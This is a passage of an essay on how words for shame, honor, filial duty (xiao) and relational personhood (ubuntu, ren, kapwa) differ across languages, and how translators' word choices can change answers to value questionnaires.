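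Kollareth and colleagues conclude that English "shame" has a moral sense that the other two words mostly lack. But the difference could also come from the stories they used. All three mishaps in the first study happen in front of an audience, while nobody catches the character stealing or cheating. Since Spaniards think of *vergüenza* as something felt in the presence of others, they might have rated it much higher if a guard had caught the thief. Kollareth and colleagues acknowledge that the students also had no word for embarrassment to choose. With that option, Americans might have rated shame lower for belching.

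The third study avoids the first of these problems because it used no stories. It asked 117 students to imagine feeling shame and rate how similar it was to other emotions, from 1 for "very similar" to 7 for "not at all similar". Americans rated guilt as very close to shame, at 1.72, while the ratings were 3.26 in Spanish and 3.33 in Malayalam. The three groups gave nearly the same answers when comparing sadness with other emotions, so the difference for shame probably doesn't come from how they used the scale. These results are good evidence that the English word for shame is closer to guilt than the Spanish and Malayalam words are, though all the participants were students and most were women.

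English may be the unusual language here. In an earlier comparison, the anthropologist Daniel Fessler found that Californians' accounts of shame often involved guilt, while accounts of *malu*, the equivalent word in Bengkulu, Indonesia, did not. Kollareth and colleagues suggest adding "shame" to the list of culture-specific emotion words, alongside *Schadenfreude*.

The English word "shame" has also changed in meaning. Before about 950 it was more about low status, such as being poor or unskilled. It became more closely connected with moral standards between 1050 and 1150, and explicitly with guilt by the seventeenth century. *The Archeology of Emotion Concepts* compared old and new dictionaries and found that "shame" and *vergüenza* overlapped to different degrees at different times.

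### Over a hundred Chinese expressions

A translator has a less obvious first choice for "shame" in Chinese than in Spanish. Li, Wang and Fischer (2004) collected 113 Chinese expressions related to shame and had Chinese speakers sort them by similarity. *On the biological and cultural evolution of shame* (Jaffe, Flórez and colleagues, 2014) reports that the expressions fell into two large groups. One was about the ashamed person's state and contained fear of losing face, the feeling after losing it, and guilt. The other was about consequences and other people's reactions, and contained disgrace, embarrassment, and shamelessness and its condemnation.

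Many of the 113 expressions are proverbs and figures of speech, and English would have a long list too if it included ones like "I wish the ground would swallow me up". How the expressions were grouped is more informative than how many there were. Guilt, which English speakers tend to treat as separate from shame, was grouped as one kind of shame. Expressions for calling someone else shameless belonged to the same family, although the speaker need not feel any shame.

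Even the common Chinese words for shame differ in ways that matter for a questionnaire. *Diu lian*, literally "lose face", typically follows a failure in public. *Can kui*, which dictionaries translate as "ashamed", fits a student who is playing video games and sees classmates hard at work. The feeling is mild and often private, and it makes people want to do better. *Xiu chi* is much stronger and often follows a serious moral failure. Psychologists writing in Chinese mostly use it for shame, and it is probably the best match for the English word in its strong sense. If a translator chose *can kui* instead, the questionnaire would measure a milder feeling, which more people would presumably admit to.

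It is also unclear whether Chinese words divide neatly into shame words and guilt words. *Understanding Shame and Guilt in Chinese Culture* reports three studies in which Mandarin speakers recalled occasions for such feelings. The studies started from seven terms that the psychologist Olwen Bedford identified in 2004, and three clusters fitted the answers better than two. The number of clusters may well depend on which words researchers include and what they ask about them, but the result is a reason not to assume that Chinese words follow the English division between shame and guilt.

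### What a count of 64 languages can show

The studies discussed so far compared a few languages. Jaffe and colleagues looked at 64 and concluded, more reassuringly, that all of them have at least one word for shame and one for guilt. They looked up "shame", "guilt", "pain", "embarrassment" and "fear" in Google Translate in 2013 and counted the synonyms it listed. For Yanomami, a language of the Amazon and Orinoco region, they used a dictionary instead.

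Most languages had more words for shame than for guilt, by about two to one. In 14 languages, including Arabic, French, Spanish and Turkish, at least one word covered both shame and embarrassment. The team assumed that people develop more words for things that matter more to them, so it compared the counts with an old distinction between "shame societies", which control behavior through the threat of disgrace, and "guilt societies", which rely on conscience. Japanese, Chinese, Persian and Arabic had at least two words for shame for every word for guilt, and English had a lower ratio, as the distinction would predict.

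The English figures show how fragile this is. The list has one English word for shame and four for guilt: "guilt", "fault", "blame" and "onus". For English, the team started from the Spanish words *vergüenza* and *culpa*, and *culpa* also means "fault" and "blame". A thesaurus would add "disgrace", "humiliation" and "mortification" to the shame column. The French and Italian lists include *dommage* and *peccato*, which translate "shame" only in sentences like "What a shame that it rained". Jaffe and colleagues themselves point out that Czech had three words for shame and Slovak nine, although the two languages are very similar.

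The finding that every language has some word for shame doesn't depend on exact counts, but it was nearly guaranteed, because a translation program returns something for "shame" in every language it covers, whether or not the match is good. For Spanish it returned *vergüenza*, but it could not indicate that students in Madrid would hardly use the word for a thief. Its Chinese translations showed no overlap between shame and guilt, although the sorting study had placed one inside the other.

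Yanomami, the one language for which the team consulted speakers, was the clearest exception. The team interviewed 16 speakers of Sanema, a Yanomami dialect, about the word *kili*. The Sanema feel *kili* when others catch them stealing and when everybody looks at their underwear. They also feel it when a big cat appears in the forest or a doctor gives them an injection. Somebody compiling a word list could reasonably enter *kili* under either "shame" or "fear".

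A count like this is still useful for choosing what to study. If a language has one word for shame and embarrassment, a translator should check whether an item about shame will sound like one about awkwardness. Linguists have since used better data to compare emotion words across thousands of languages. But only a study of how people use the words can show whether they would answer a question the same way if one word replaced another.

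### When shame is a virtue

Both the Hindi and the Bengali lists in that count include *lajja* as a word for shame. *Emotion without a Word* (Mukherjee and Das, 2018) gives three Bengali sentences in which the word means different things. In the first, a boy falsely accused of theft hangs his head in *lajja*, which is shame. In the second, *lajja* is a woman's finery, and the translator suggested "coyness" or "demureness". In the third, a girl turns red with *lajja* when someone mentions marriage. Only the first sentence describes a painful reaction to disgrace.

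Mukherjee and Das also compared Bengali literature with its English translations. The translators used only three English words for *lajja*, but a wide and inconsistent range for *obhiman*, the hurt anger that people feel toward someone they love. By the paper's test, *lajja* overlaps with a few English words, while *obhiman* has no near match. These translations are better evidence than a dictionary entry because each translator had to find a word that worked in a particular sentence.

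*Lajja* can also be a form of praise. The anthropologists Usha Menon and Richard Shweder studied the word in the eastern Indian state of Odisha. Kollareth and colleagues cite their work for a task in which people grouped emotion words, where Americans put shame with a negative emotion and Indians put it with a positive one. Menon and Shweder's title, *Kali's Tongue*, refers to the goddess Kali, whom artists show with her tongue out. Many Hindus in Odisha say that she is biting it in *lajja*, which restrains her after she steps on her husband, the god Shiva.

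*lajjA in Indian Psychology* traces *lajja* through Sanskrit and Hindi dictionaries, a modern epic, proverbs and scriptures, including a hymn in the *Durga Saptashati* that describes the goddess as present in all beings in the form of *lajja*. The chapter concludes that *lajja* has both an inner and an outward side and combines what Western psychologists separate as guilt and shame. This is almost the reverse of the Malayalam result, in which *nanakedu* had little to do with guilt. "The Indian concept of shame" is therefore too broad a label for either finding.

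English and Spanish have traces of the same idea. "Have you no shame?" treats shame as something a decent person should have, and Spaniards call a scoundrel a *sinvergüenza*, a person without *vergüenza*. But the sense that comes to mind first can differ between languages. An English speaker who agrees that "people today have too little shame" is probably thinking of wrongdoers who don't regret what they did. If the statement used *lajja* instead, it could easily be about immodest clothes or talking back to one's elders. Readers of the two versions might both agree while endorsing different values.

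In Sri Lanka, the equivalent term is *læjja-baya*. *Embodied shame and gendered demeanours in young women in Sri Lanka* reports that for women it means modesty, purity, innocence and self-effacement. The study reanalyzed interviews with 24 mother-daughter pairs from earlier research on nonfatal suicidal acts. Many of the acts followed accusations that a girl had behaved improperly. Even a false rumor could threaten her chances of marriage and her family's honor. The interviews come from families in crisis, so they don't show how often this happens, but they show why a translator who has found a word for shame may also need one for honor.

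### Words for honor

English "honor" has several meanings. A man of honor keeps his word, a guest of honor receives public respect, and in older novels a woman who loses her honor has had sex outside marriage. Turkish, Arabic and Urdu speakers have more than one word for these meanings, or use one word with a different emphasis. The table gives the main meaning of each of six common words, all of which have other uses.

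| Word | Main concern | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| *onur* (Turkish) | Personal dignity and self-respect | *Onur Yürüyüşü*, a Pride march |
| *şeref* (Turkish) | Good standing and public esteem | *şeref konuğu*, a guest of honor |
| *namus* (Turkish) | Sexual propriety, especially of the women in a family; also honesty | *namus cinayeti*, an honor killing |
| *sharaf* (Arabic) | Standing of a person or family, which good conduct can raise | *jarimat sharaf*, an honor crime |
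| *ʿird* (Arabic) | Reputation that others can violate, often through the women of a family | An attack on someone's *ʿird* |
| *izzat* (Urdu and Hindi) | Respect and reputation, often of a whole family | *izzat karna*, to respect someone |

Anthropologists often contrast *sharaf*, which a man can gain through courage or generosity, with *ʿird*, which a family can only keep or lose. The contrast is helpful but not strict. As the table shows, the modern Arabic term for an honor crime uses *sharaf*, although the supposed offense is usually sexual. *ʿIrd* also has a wider meaning in older texts. In his farewell sermon, the Prophet Muhammad declared people's lives, property and *ʿird* inviolable, using the word to mean more than women's chastity.

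*Izzat* covers a similar range with a single word. To do someone's *izzat* is to show them respect, and *be-izzati* is an insult or humiliation. But to "rob" a woman of her *izzat* is a euphemism for rape. The phrase describes the crime as a loss of her honor, which is a good reason to keep it out of a questionnaire.

*Namus* can mean honesty as well as chastity. A *namuslu* shopkeeper is an honest one, and members of the Turkish parliament swear their oath of office on their *namus* and their *şeref*, which one English version of the constitution translates as "honor and integrity". Which meaning people think of depends heavily on whom the sentence is about. It is usually honesty in a sentence about business, but is likely to be chastity in one about somebody's daughter.

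In *Cultural Prototypes and Dimensions of Honor* (2014), the psychologists Susan Cross, Ayşe Uskul and their colleagues asked people in Turkey and the northern United States what honor consists of. The two groups listed substantially different features. But when other participants rated the features, the ratings in both countries formed the same three broad dimensions: self-respect, moral behavior, and social status and respect. Participants in the two countries also gave these dimensions similar importance, but the way the dimensions related to other attitudes differed between the countries.

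This makes it harder to claim that Turks and Americans simply have different concepts of honor, but the choice of Turkish word in a questionnaire still matters. The three dimensions are general, while a test item usually concerns one particular act, and the groups differed most in their particular examples. A study of this kind also has to choose which word to ask about, and Turks would very likely mention sexual conduct more often when listing the features of *namus* than when listing those of *onur*.

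### One question about family honor, asked three ways

Suppose a value test contains this vignette: "Elif is 24 and lives with her parents in a small town. She leaves home to marry a man they have rejected, and the neighbors are talking about it. Did Elif damage her family's honor?" The answers run from 0, "not at all", to 4, "very much".

A Turkish translator could end the question with *Elif ailesinin onuruna zarar verdi mi?*, or replace *onuruna* with *şerefine* or *namusuna*. All three versions are grammatical, and a back-translator would probably write "honor" for each.

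With *onur*, the question is mainly about dignity. Respondents have to decide whether Elif humiliated her parents by ignoring their wishes. Someone who thinks adults should choose their own husbands may answer 0, even if the whole town is gossiping.

With *şeref*, the gossip matters much more, because the question is now about the family's standing. The same person may answer 3 while thinking the neighbors are wrong. This answer is partly a prediction about other people, so a researcher would be wrong to read it as the respondent's own moral view.

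With *namus*, the question suggests that Elif may have done something sexually improper, though the English story includes no such detail. Some respondents will try to fill in what's missing, such as whether she lived with the man before the wedding. Others will think that marriage settles the matter and answer 0. Still others may object to the question itself, since people have used the word to justify violence against women like Elif.

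A respondent might think that Elif hurt her parents' dignity a little, lost the family some respect in town and did nothing sexually wrong. This respondent might answer 1, 3 and 0 to the three versions. Her opinion of Elif is the same each time, but the translator's choice moves her score by up to three points on a five-point scale. A language model could give three different answers for the same reason.

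The translator can't solve this by using one word throughout the test. Suppose the next vignette asks whether Elif's father has damaged his honor by selling spoiled meat in his shop. *Namus* would fit quite well here, because in a story about a shopkeeper it suggests honesty. An English-speaking researcher would see "honor" in both items and might average the two scores, although the first item would be about a daughter's sexual conduct and the second about a shopkeeper's honesty.

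## What changes when words for filial duty and relational personhood are translated?

Elif's neighbors might also say she had failed in her duty to her parents. Chinese speakers have a word for that duty, *xiao*, and call a child who neglects it *bu xiao*, "unfilial". The word applies to grown children at least as much as to young ones.

### What *xiao* includes

In the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, several people ask him about *xiao* and get different answers. He tells one that people now think feeding their parents is enough, but they also feed their dogs and horses, and without respect there is no difference. He tells another not to disobey. When a student asks what that means, Confucius explains that children should follow the rites in serving their parents while their parents are alive, in burying them, and in sacrificing to them afterwards.

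The *Xiaojing*, a short classic on the subject, extends *xiao* beyond the family. In James Legge's Victorian translation, on the Chinese Text Project website, *xiao* begins with serving one's parents, proceeds to serving the ruler and ends with forming one's own character. The encyclopedia article *Filial piety* also lists having male heirs, getting on with one's brothers and talking one's parents out of doing wrong as parts of it.

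The duty to talk parents out of wrongdoing limits the duty to obey them. In a later chapter of the *Xiaojing*, a disciple asks whether a son who obeys his father's orders is filial. Confucius is appalled by the question and answers that a son must argue with a father who is about to do wrong, and that mere obedience would not be *xiao*.

### "Filial piety" and "family reverence"

The usual English translation is "filial piety". "Piety" once included duty to parents and country, like the Latin *pietas*, but most people now use it only for religious devotion. "Filial" is rare in conversation, so the whole phrase sounds formal and religious.

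The translation has also changed what the English phrase means. St. André's *Translation and conceptual change* describes how writers began to pair "filial piety" with *xiao* in the seventeenth century. At that time the phrase meant a natural impulse that Christians expected of everyone, and China seemed a particularly good example of it. English writers later came to see a conflict between filial piety and romantic love, and increasingly associated the phrase with the Chinese. By the end of the nineteenth century they thought that extreme filial piety was holding China back. A dictionary could have given the same translation throughout, even though the English phrase had lost much of its approval. An English speaker who sees "filial piety" in a questionnaire today may be rating an idea of China as much as a duty to parents.

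The philosophers Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames translate *xiao* as "family reverence" or "family feeling" to avoid the Christian associations of "piety". They use these terms in *Family Reverence (xiao 孝) as the Source of Consummatory Conduct (ren 仁)* (2008) to defend the place of the family in Confucian ethics. In their book *Confucian Role Ethics* (2016), they argue more broadly that using "Heaven", "righteousness" and "benevolence" in translations of the Confucian classics made Confucianism look like a second-rate form of Christianity.

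The word "reverence" in "family reverence" still sounds religious, and "family" doesn't specify who owes what to whom. The phrase could describe a father who adores his children, but *xiao* is what they owe him. The English phrase works better in a translation of a classic, where an introduction can explain it, than in a questionnaire.

### Two kinds of filial piety

Psychologists who tried to measure filial piety got contradictory results. *Chinese students' filial piety beliefs and procrastination in mathematics learning* cites studies that linked filial piety to rigid thinking, neuroticism and lower creativity, and others that linked it to closer families and better relations between generations. The psychologists Kuang-Hui Yeh and Olwen Bedford proposed that researchers had been measuring two things at once. One, reciprocal filial piety, is caring for one's parents out of gratitude and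 affection. The other, authoritarian filial piety, is putting their wishes before one's own because of their higher position in the family.

Bedford and Yeh connect this division with Chinese history in *The History and the Future of the Psychology of Filial Piety*. They write that thinkers before 221 BCE emphasized affection between parent and child, but that from the Han dynasty to the end of the Qing in 1911 the emphasis was on hierarchy.

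Their scale has eight statements for each kind, and respondents rate each statement from 1 ("extremely unimportant") to 6 ("extremely important"). The table shows some of the statements, as quoted in *Mental Health of Chinese People During the COVID-19 Pandemic* and *A Cross-Cultural Study of Filial Piety and Palliative Care Knowledge*.

| Reciprocal | Authoritarian |
|---|---|
| Talk frequently with my parents to understand their thoughts and feelings | Take my parents' suggestions even when I do not agree with them |
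| Support my parents' livelihood to make their lives more comfortable | Give up my aspirations to meet my parents' expectations |
| Be concerned about my parents' health | Have at least one son for the succession of the family name |

In the pandemic study, the two halves had reliabilities of 0.92 and 0.86 out of a maximum of 1, meaning people who rated one statement in a half highly tended to rate the others in that half highly too.

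The two kinds of filial piety are also linked to different life outcomes. *Adolescents' Filial Piety Attitudes in Relation to Their Perceived Parenting Styles* cites studies in which young people with stronger reciprocal filial piety were more satisfied with life, did better at school, got on better with others and were less likely to bully people online. Yeh and Bedford's model predicts worse outcomes for the authoritarian kind.

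The two kinds of filial piety don't divide simply into good and bad, however. *The impact of college students' dual filial piety on filial practice* looked at what students did for their parents. Neither kind had a significant direct association with these actions after the study accounted for students' relationship with their parents and their perception of filial duty. Authoritarian filial piety still had an indirect association, mainly through the relationship with parents. These are correlations, so getting on well with their parents may also have made students more grateful.

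Researchers have also used the model outside Asia. *Applying the Dual Filial Piety Model in the United States* compares Asian and Caucasian Americans and notes that people in Western societies care for their aging parents too. English has no everyday word for *xiao*, but English speakers would recognize most of the reciprocal statements in the table.

### What an item about obedience leaves out

The MFQ-2 item discussed earlier, "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue", resembles the authoritarian statements. It does not cover gratitude, care for parents in old age or remembrance of the dead.

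Suppose two sisters, Mei and Lan, fill in both questionnaires. Mei calls her parents every evening and pays for her father's medicine, but she chose a career and a husband they disliked. Lan has always obeyed her parents but rarely asks how they are. Mei averages 5.5 on the reciprocal statements and 2 on the authoritarian ones, while Lan averages 2.5 and 5. Over all sixteen statements, both sisters average 3.75. But on the obedience item, Mei might choose 2 out of 5 and Lan 5. A researcher with only that item would conclude that Lan takes her duty to her parents much more seriously than Mei does.

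The item belongs to a scale for respect for authority, so it's reasonable that it leaves out the rest of *xiao*, but it would be a mistake to treat the answer as a measure of how much someone values filial duty. A translator trying to make the item sound natural in Chinese could also change what it measures. *Fucong*, "to obey", would keep the item about obedience. But *xiaoshun*, the everyday word for being good to one's parents, combines *xiao* with a word for compliance, and Mei might well give that version a 5.

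### *Ubuntu* and its proverb

*Xiao* is about what people owe particular relatives. Some languages also have words that connect relationships with being a person at all. One is *ubuntu*, from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, which include Zulu and Xhosa. *Umuntu* means "person" and the prefix *ubu-* forms abstract nouns, so "humanness" is a fairly literal translation. Desmond Tutu, the archbishop who led South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, wrote that saying someone has *ubuntu* is high praise, meaning that they are generous, hospitable, caring and compassionate.

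People often explain the word with a proverb, *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". The philosopher Thaddeus Metz points out that this can be a description or an instruction (in *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy*, ed. Ukpokolo, 2017). As a description, it means people depend on a community to become who they are. As an instruction, it means they should become better people by supporting others. An English speaker who read the proverb in a questionnaire might strongly agree with it because babies learn to talk from adults, without accepting any duty to the neighbors.

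The link between *ubuntu* and the proverb may be quite recent. In a doctoral thesis, Gade (2013) traced the word in print back to 1846. Until 1950, writers seem always to have defined it as a human quality. Later writers also called it a philosophy, an ethic or a worldview, and in 1980 Stanlake and Tommie Marie Samkange proposed it as a political philosophy for the new Zimbabwe. The earliest text Gade found that connects *ubuntu* with the proverb is from 1992.

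South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 then declared "a need for ubuntu but not for victimization", without defining the term. Many writers tried to define it, and the proverb became a standard part of their definitions. Some even claimed that the proverb was the word's literal meaning. Gade suggests that the idea that people are interconnected was attractive because it contradicted apartheid, the policy of racial separation that was just ending.

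This history is better evidence of how *ubuntu* was used in writing than in speech. As far as Gade could find, only people of European descent wrote about *ubuntu* before the 1950s. Zulu and Xhosa speakers could have connected the word with the proverb for generations without any of these writers recording it.

### Can someone fail to be a person?

The philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued in 1984 that in African thought, people become persons gradually, by taking part in the life of a community and meeting their obligations. On this view, being born human is not enough, and people can fail to become persons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* illustrates the idea that personhood comes in degrees with a remark by Kenneth Kaunda, Zambia's former president, who praised Margaret Thatcher as "truly a person". This sounds strange as praise in English, because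 the word "person" normally applies to every human.

Menkiti supported his view with evidence from language and funerals. English speakers can call a baby "it", which he took as a sign that a baby is not yet a person, and African communities mourn a child with less ceremony than an old person. The Ghanaian philosopher Gyekye (2002), in *Person and community in African thought*, rejects both arguments. He is surprised that anyone would draw conclusions about African thought from an English pronoun. Akan, a language of Ghana, uses one pronoun for a man, a woman and a dog, so by Menkiti's reasoning even an old man would not be a person. The smaller ceremony for a child may have another explanation, since some Akan people believe that too much grief could make the mother infertile or drive the child too far away to be reborn. Old people who achieved little may also get a poor funeral.

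In Gyekye's own view, human beings are persons from the start because they have a capacity for reason and moral choice, though in children this capacity is still potential. Someone who fails to gain social status is still a person. The community only partly shapes people, since they can question or reject its values. He calls this position moderate communitarianism and argues that it leaves room for individual rights.

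Yet some of Gyekye's evidence seems to support Menkiti's view. Akan speakers say *onnye nipa* ("he is not a person") about someone cruel or selfish, and call someone admirable "a real person". Gyekye takes these phrases as judgments of conduct that don't affect someone's basic standing as a person.

Much of the disagreement between Gyekye and Menkiti disappears once two senses of "person" are separated. Gyekye mostly defends the claim that every human being has moral standing, while Menkiti mostly describes the achievement of living as a human being should. They could still disagree about the consequences of failing, for example whether someone who ignores every obligation keeps the same rights. The two senses also create a problem for translators. "Every human being is a person" is almost too obvious to ask about in English, but an Akan version might sound like the claim that everyone behaves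 well.

### Metz's principle

Metz wanted to turn *ubuntu* into a principle that philosophers could compare with utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. He started from twelve moral judgments, six of which he thinks Africans and Westerners share, such as that it is wrong to kill innocent people for money. He thinks the other six are more common in Africa, including that it is wrong to settle policy over people's dissent instead of seeking consensus, and that it is wrong to ignore others and the customs of the community. To support the judgment about ignoring others and their customs, he cites a survey of nuns at a convent. After their chores and prayers, the German nuns often went on knitting or sewing while the African nuns talked, and each group thought the other morally lacking.

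Metz then looked for a principle that would explain all twelve judgments. Promoting people's well-being is not enough, because it could justify secretly stealing from someone for the greater good. Another candidate is to develop oneself through good relationships with others. But a woman who needs a kidney to survive could then argue that she should kill someone for it, since she can't have good relationships if she is dead. A ban on violating rights would block that argument, but the theory would still give the wrong reason for helping people. Metz writes that we should help them because it is good for them, not only because it makes us better.

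The most promising principle he found was that an action is right insofar as it produces harmony and reduces discord. He then revised it so that right actions respect harmonious relationships, instead of simply producing as much harmony as possible. In such relationships, people identify with each other and show solidarity. For example, punishing an innocent man to make peace in a town might produce more harmony overall, but it would hardly respect his relationship with the other townspeople.

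Metz's principle is what he thinks most Africans should believe, given their other judgments. It is not a definition of *ubuntu*, and he doesn't present it as a report of what they do believe. In *Ethical Methodology in Metz's Theory of Ubuntu*, Futter objects that Metz's method would distort *ubuntu* if the word refers to a virtue. He applies the same method to *sophrosyne*, an ancient Greek ideal often translated as "temperance". The method can't determine whether such a word refers to one virtue among several, the most basic virtue or virtue in general. This is a serious objection for anyone designing a test, because Tutu praises people's character in his examples, while Metz's principle is for judging actions.

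### *Ren* and *kapwa*

Scholars often mention two Asian words alongside *ubuntu*, but they have different uses. One is *ren*, a central term in Confucian ethics. It sounds like the Chinese word for "person", and its written character combines the signs for "person" and "two". The standard translation is "benevolence", but Rosemont and Ames prefer "consummate conduct", meaning the skill of living well in one's relationships. In their "role ethics", a person is the sum of the roles they live, such as daughter, teacher and neighbor, with no separate self underneath.

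Rosemont and Ames acknowledge that many comparative philosophers instead see Confucian ethics as a theory of virtues, roughly like Aristotle's. The literary scholar Zhang Longxi disagrees with them about translation, arguing that translators can find equivalents beneath the surface differences between languages, and that exaggerating those differences treats the Chinese as unable to think abstractly. Rosemont and Ames reply that people who assume everyone thinks alike usually assume that everyone thinks as they do. Even if Zhang is right that a good equivalent for *ren* is possible, "benevolence" could still be the wrong one.

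The common Tagalog word *kapwa* means "fellow" in *kapwa Pilipino*, "fellow Filipino", and can also mean "both". In the 1970s the psychologist Virgilio Enriquez made it the central concept of a Filipino psychology that he wanted to build from local ideas. He argued that the English word "others" contrasts other people with the self, while *kapwa* includes both. Filipinos behave differently towards outsiders and towards people they consider their own, but both groups are *kapwa*.

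A single scale for "relational personhood" would hide differences between *ubuntu*, *ren* and *kapwa*. A person can have more or less *ubuntu* or *ren*, but not more or less *kapwa*, which refers to the people with whom one shares something. The word for the moral achievement is *pakikipagkapwa*, which means treating others as fellow human beings. Confucians start from the family and extend their concern outwards, with different duties in each role, whereas some of the South Africans Gade interviewed explained *ubuntu* by describing how they would treat a stranger.

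### Where the usual translations go wrong

"Humanity" is a common translation of *ubuntu*, and it works well in a sentence like "She treated the prisoners with humanity". It fails in a question about a murderer on death row. When South Africa's Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty for murder in 1995, several judges appealed to *ubuntu*. An English speaker who agrees with them may well say that a murderer never loses his humanity. A Zulu speaker with the same opinion could say that the murderer has no *ubuntu*, though the people who spare him do. They would therefore give opposite answers to "Does this man have humanity?" if the Zulu version used *ubuntu*.

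A man might secretly give a fortune to foreign hospitals while leaving his elderly parents without food or company. His gifts would be benevolent, but he would lack *xiao*, which a passage in the *Analects* describes as the root of *ren*.

In a more famous case, a governor tells Confucius about a man so honest that he reported his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that in his village, fathers cover for their sons and sons for their fathers. The philosopher Liu Qingping argues that putting the family first leads to corruption, while Guo Qiyong defends Confucius. A reader who thinks of *ren* as general benevolence will worry about the sheep's owner and probably side with Liu. Rosemont and Ames think the son should ask how to keep his relationship with his father sound. They assume he would protest to his father and try to make things right with the owner, much as a parent might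 take a shoplifting child back to the shop.

The passage doesn't mention any such repayment, though, so their version is more favorable to Confucius than the text requires. English can't have caused the dispute, since Chinese philosophers have argued about it in Chinese. A better translation of *ren* would make the question clearer to English readers but wouldn't settle it.

"Community" is misleading as a translation of *ubuntu* in another way. Cecil Mlanjeni, a victim of human rights violations under apartheid, explained to Gade that if a stranger got lost in his area, *ubuntu* would require him to show the stranger the way, find transport if necessary and make sure the stranger felt safe. A neighborhood that chased strangers away might have a strong sense of community, but by Mlanjeni's account it would lack *ubuntu*. *African communalism, persons, and the case of non human animals* likewise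 describes *ubuntu* as closely associated with communalism but not identical to it.

### Scholars, slogans and ordinary speakers

The accounts of *ubuntu* above come mostly from philosophers, judges and church leaders, who had reasons to present it at its best. Leonhard Praeg observes in *A Report on Ubuntu* (2017) that most people think the meaning of *ubuntu* is obvious until they try to explain it. A vague word of praise is useful in politics, and Robert Mugabe, Zimbabwe's authoritarian president, appealed to *ubuntu* when he proclaimed three days of peace in 2009. Critics also point out that South Africa celebrates *ubuntu* while remaining one of the most unequal countries in the world.

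Scholars can also read the word *ubuntu* into older sources. Gade gives the example of the Xhosa novelist A. C. Jordan, who wrote in 1957 that, according to an 1864 essay, Christian converts had lost their *ubuntu*. The word does not appear in the essay. Gade also counted 23 articles mentioning *ubuntu* in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, only four of them by African authors.

Gade interviewed South Africans of African descent between 2008 and 2010 about the meaning of *ubuntu* and compared their answers with written sources. Some described it as a moral quality, others as a philosophy or worldview in which people are interconnected, and some gave both answers. Cecilia Hlokofa, who was beaten in an attack in which her husband was shot dead, said that *ubuntu* meant staying calm towards someone who had wronged her. She agreed when her interpreter summed this up as forgiving people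 whatever they had done.

Gade also found disagreement about who counts as a person. Some people included every human being, while others included only black people, only those who had been incorporated into personhood, or only those who behaved acceptably. So two people could agree that "a person is a person through other persons" but disagree about whether this applied to their white neighbor.

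Gade set out to map the range of opinions, so his interviews can't show how common each view is. He found some of his interviewees through a support group for apartheid victims and an institute for reconciliation, so forgiveness may have come up more often than it would have among the general public. Free-listing with a broader sample, as in the studies of *bu daode*, would be a good next step.

Ordinary speakers have provided more evidence about *xiao*, though most studies asked them to rate statements that psychologists had chosen. In Buchtel's first study, Beijing students brought up unfilial behavior without seeing any such list, so *xiao* clearly matters to people other than philosophers. But "unfilial" could mean abandoning a sick mother or marrying someone she dislikes, and researchers would have to ask for details to know which one a speaker meant.

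## Does a language without the word lack the concept?

English speakers don't need a word for *xiao* to understand why Mei phones her parents every evening. People are often less generous about other languages. When they hear that a language has no word for "guilt", some conclude that its speakers have no idea of guilt, or even that they never feel guilty. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

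1. The language has no word for guilt.
2. People have a word for every concept they have.
3. So its speakers have no concept of guilt.
4. People without a concept of guilt do not feel guilty.
5. So its speakers do not feel guilty.

Even the claim that a language lacks a word for something needs checking, because the language may express it in other ways. Hupka, Lenton and Hutchison note that Zuni speakers express shame, disgust and disappointment with different exclamations instead of emotion words. Arawak has no word for disgust, but its speakers can say that something smells bad or evil. There are real gaps too. In *The Cognitive and Cultural Foundations of Moral Behavior*, Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues report that the Tsimane' of Bolivia have no word for "moral", so researchers asking them about the morally correct way to divide money used *ruijsis*, which is about appropriate behavior.

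People can have a concept without having a word for it. Wu and Dunning (2018), in *Hypocognition*, mention "shoeburyness", a joke word for the warmth of a chair that someone has just left. Most people knew this warmth, and could tell it from other kinds, long before they came across the word. Sauter (2018), in *Is there a role for language in emotion perception?*, makes a similar point about English speakers who are delighted to discover "schadenfreude" because they recognize what it describes.

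Borrowing is slightly weaker evidence. English speakers took "taboo" from Tongan in the eighteenth century and soon used it without difficulty. They may already have had the concept, or they may have put it together from others, such as "forbidden" and "sacred". They also changed the word's meaning, since a taboo subject in English is usually just an embarrassing one. Borrowing shows that people can acquire a concept their language has no word for, but not always that they had it before they borrowed the word.

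### Feelings without names

Experiments can test whether people can feel or recognize something they have no word for. Yucatec Maya has no words that distinguish disgust from anger. *Categorical perception of emotional expressions does not require lexical categories* (Sauter, Le Guen and Haun, 2011) compared its speakers with German speakers. People generally tell two faces apart more easily when the faces show different emotions than when they show the same one, even if the physical difference is equally large. The Maya speakers had as large an advantage for disgust and anger as the German speakers did.

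Guilt is closer to morality, and the Rarámuri, an Indigenous people of northern Mexico, have no clear word for it. A dictionary lists two, but bilingual speakers rejected both. One means being legally responsible, and the other refers to whatever started a chain of events. Psychologists asked 54 Rarámuri adults to describe occasions when they had felt *riwérama*, the word for shame. Students in the Netherlands and Indonesia then read the descriptions, without the emotion words, and rated how much shame and guilt they would feel in each situation. They expected to feel more guilt than shame in about a third of them.

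The psychologists then asked other Rarámuri how they would react in 18 situations of this kind. The thought of having harmed somebody tended to go with wanting to apologize. Hiding tended to go with feeling hot, and students associate both with shame. Of the 28 items, 19 fitted the pattern from earlier studies of students. Blushing was one of the exceptions, because the Rarámuri connected it with reactions typical of guilt.

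This is good evidence against the idea that people can't feel what they can't name. But the list of reactions came from research with students, which biased the study towards finding distinctions that students make over ones that only the Rarámuri make. The results are also weaker evidence about concepts than about feelings. A baby can feel hungry without having a concept of hunger, and someone could react differently to a theft and a stumble without thinking of the reactions as different kinds. Wierzbicka, who wants proof before she credits people with a concept they have no word for, could therefore accept the Rarámuri results and still ask for that proof.

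### Hypocognition

A weaker claim is that people notice, discuss and teach something less if they have no word for it. The anthropologist Robert Levy suggested this in 1973, after fieldwork in Tahiti. Tahitians who had suffered a painful loss described themselves to him as sick or strange rather than sad. Levy called this hypocognition. By contrast, Tahitians had a great deal to say about anger but rarely showed it.

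It is hard to know what Levy's Tahitians felt. In *Emotions*, van Brakel (1993) reports that those who also spoke French used *triste* ("sad") as a synonym for "tired", and he lists three explanations. They may have been sad but able to express it only as a kind of bodily pain. They may have had a feeling that they could interpret either as sadness or as an illness caused by a spirit. Or they may have had an emotion other than sadness. Van Brakel suspects there may be no objective answer.

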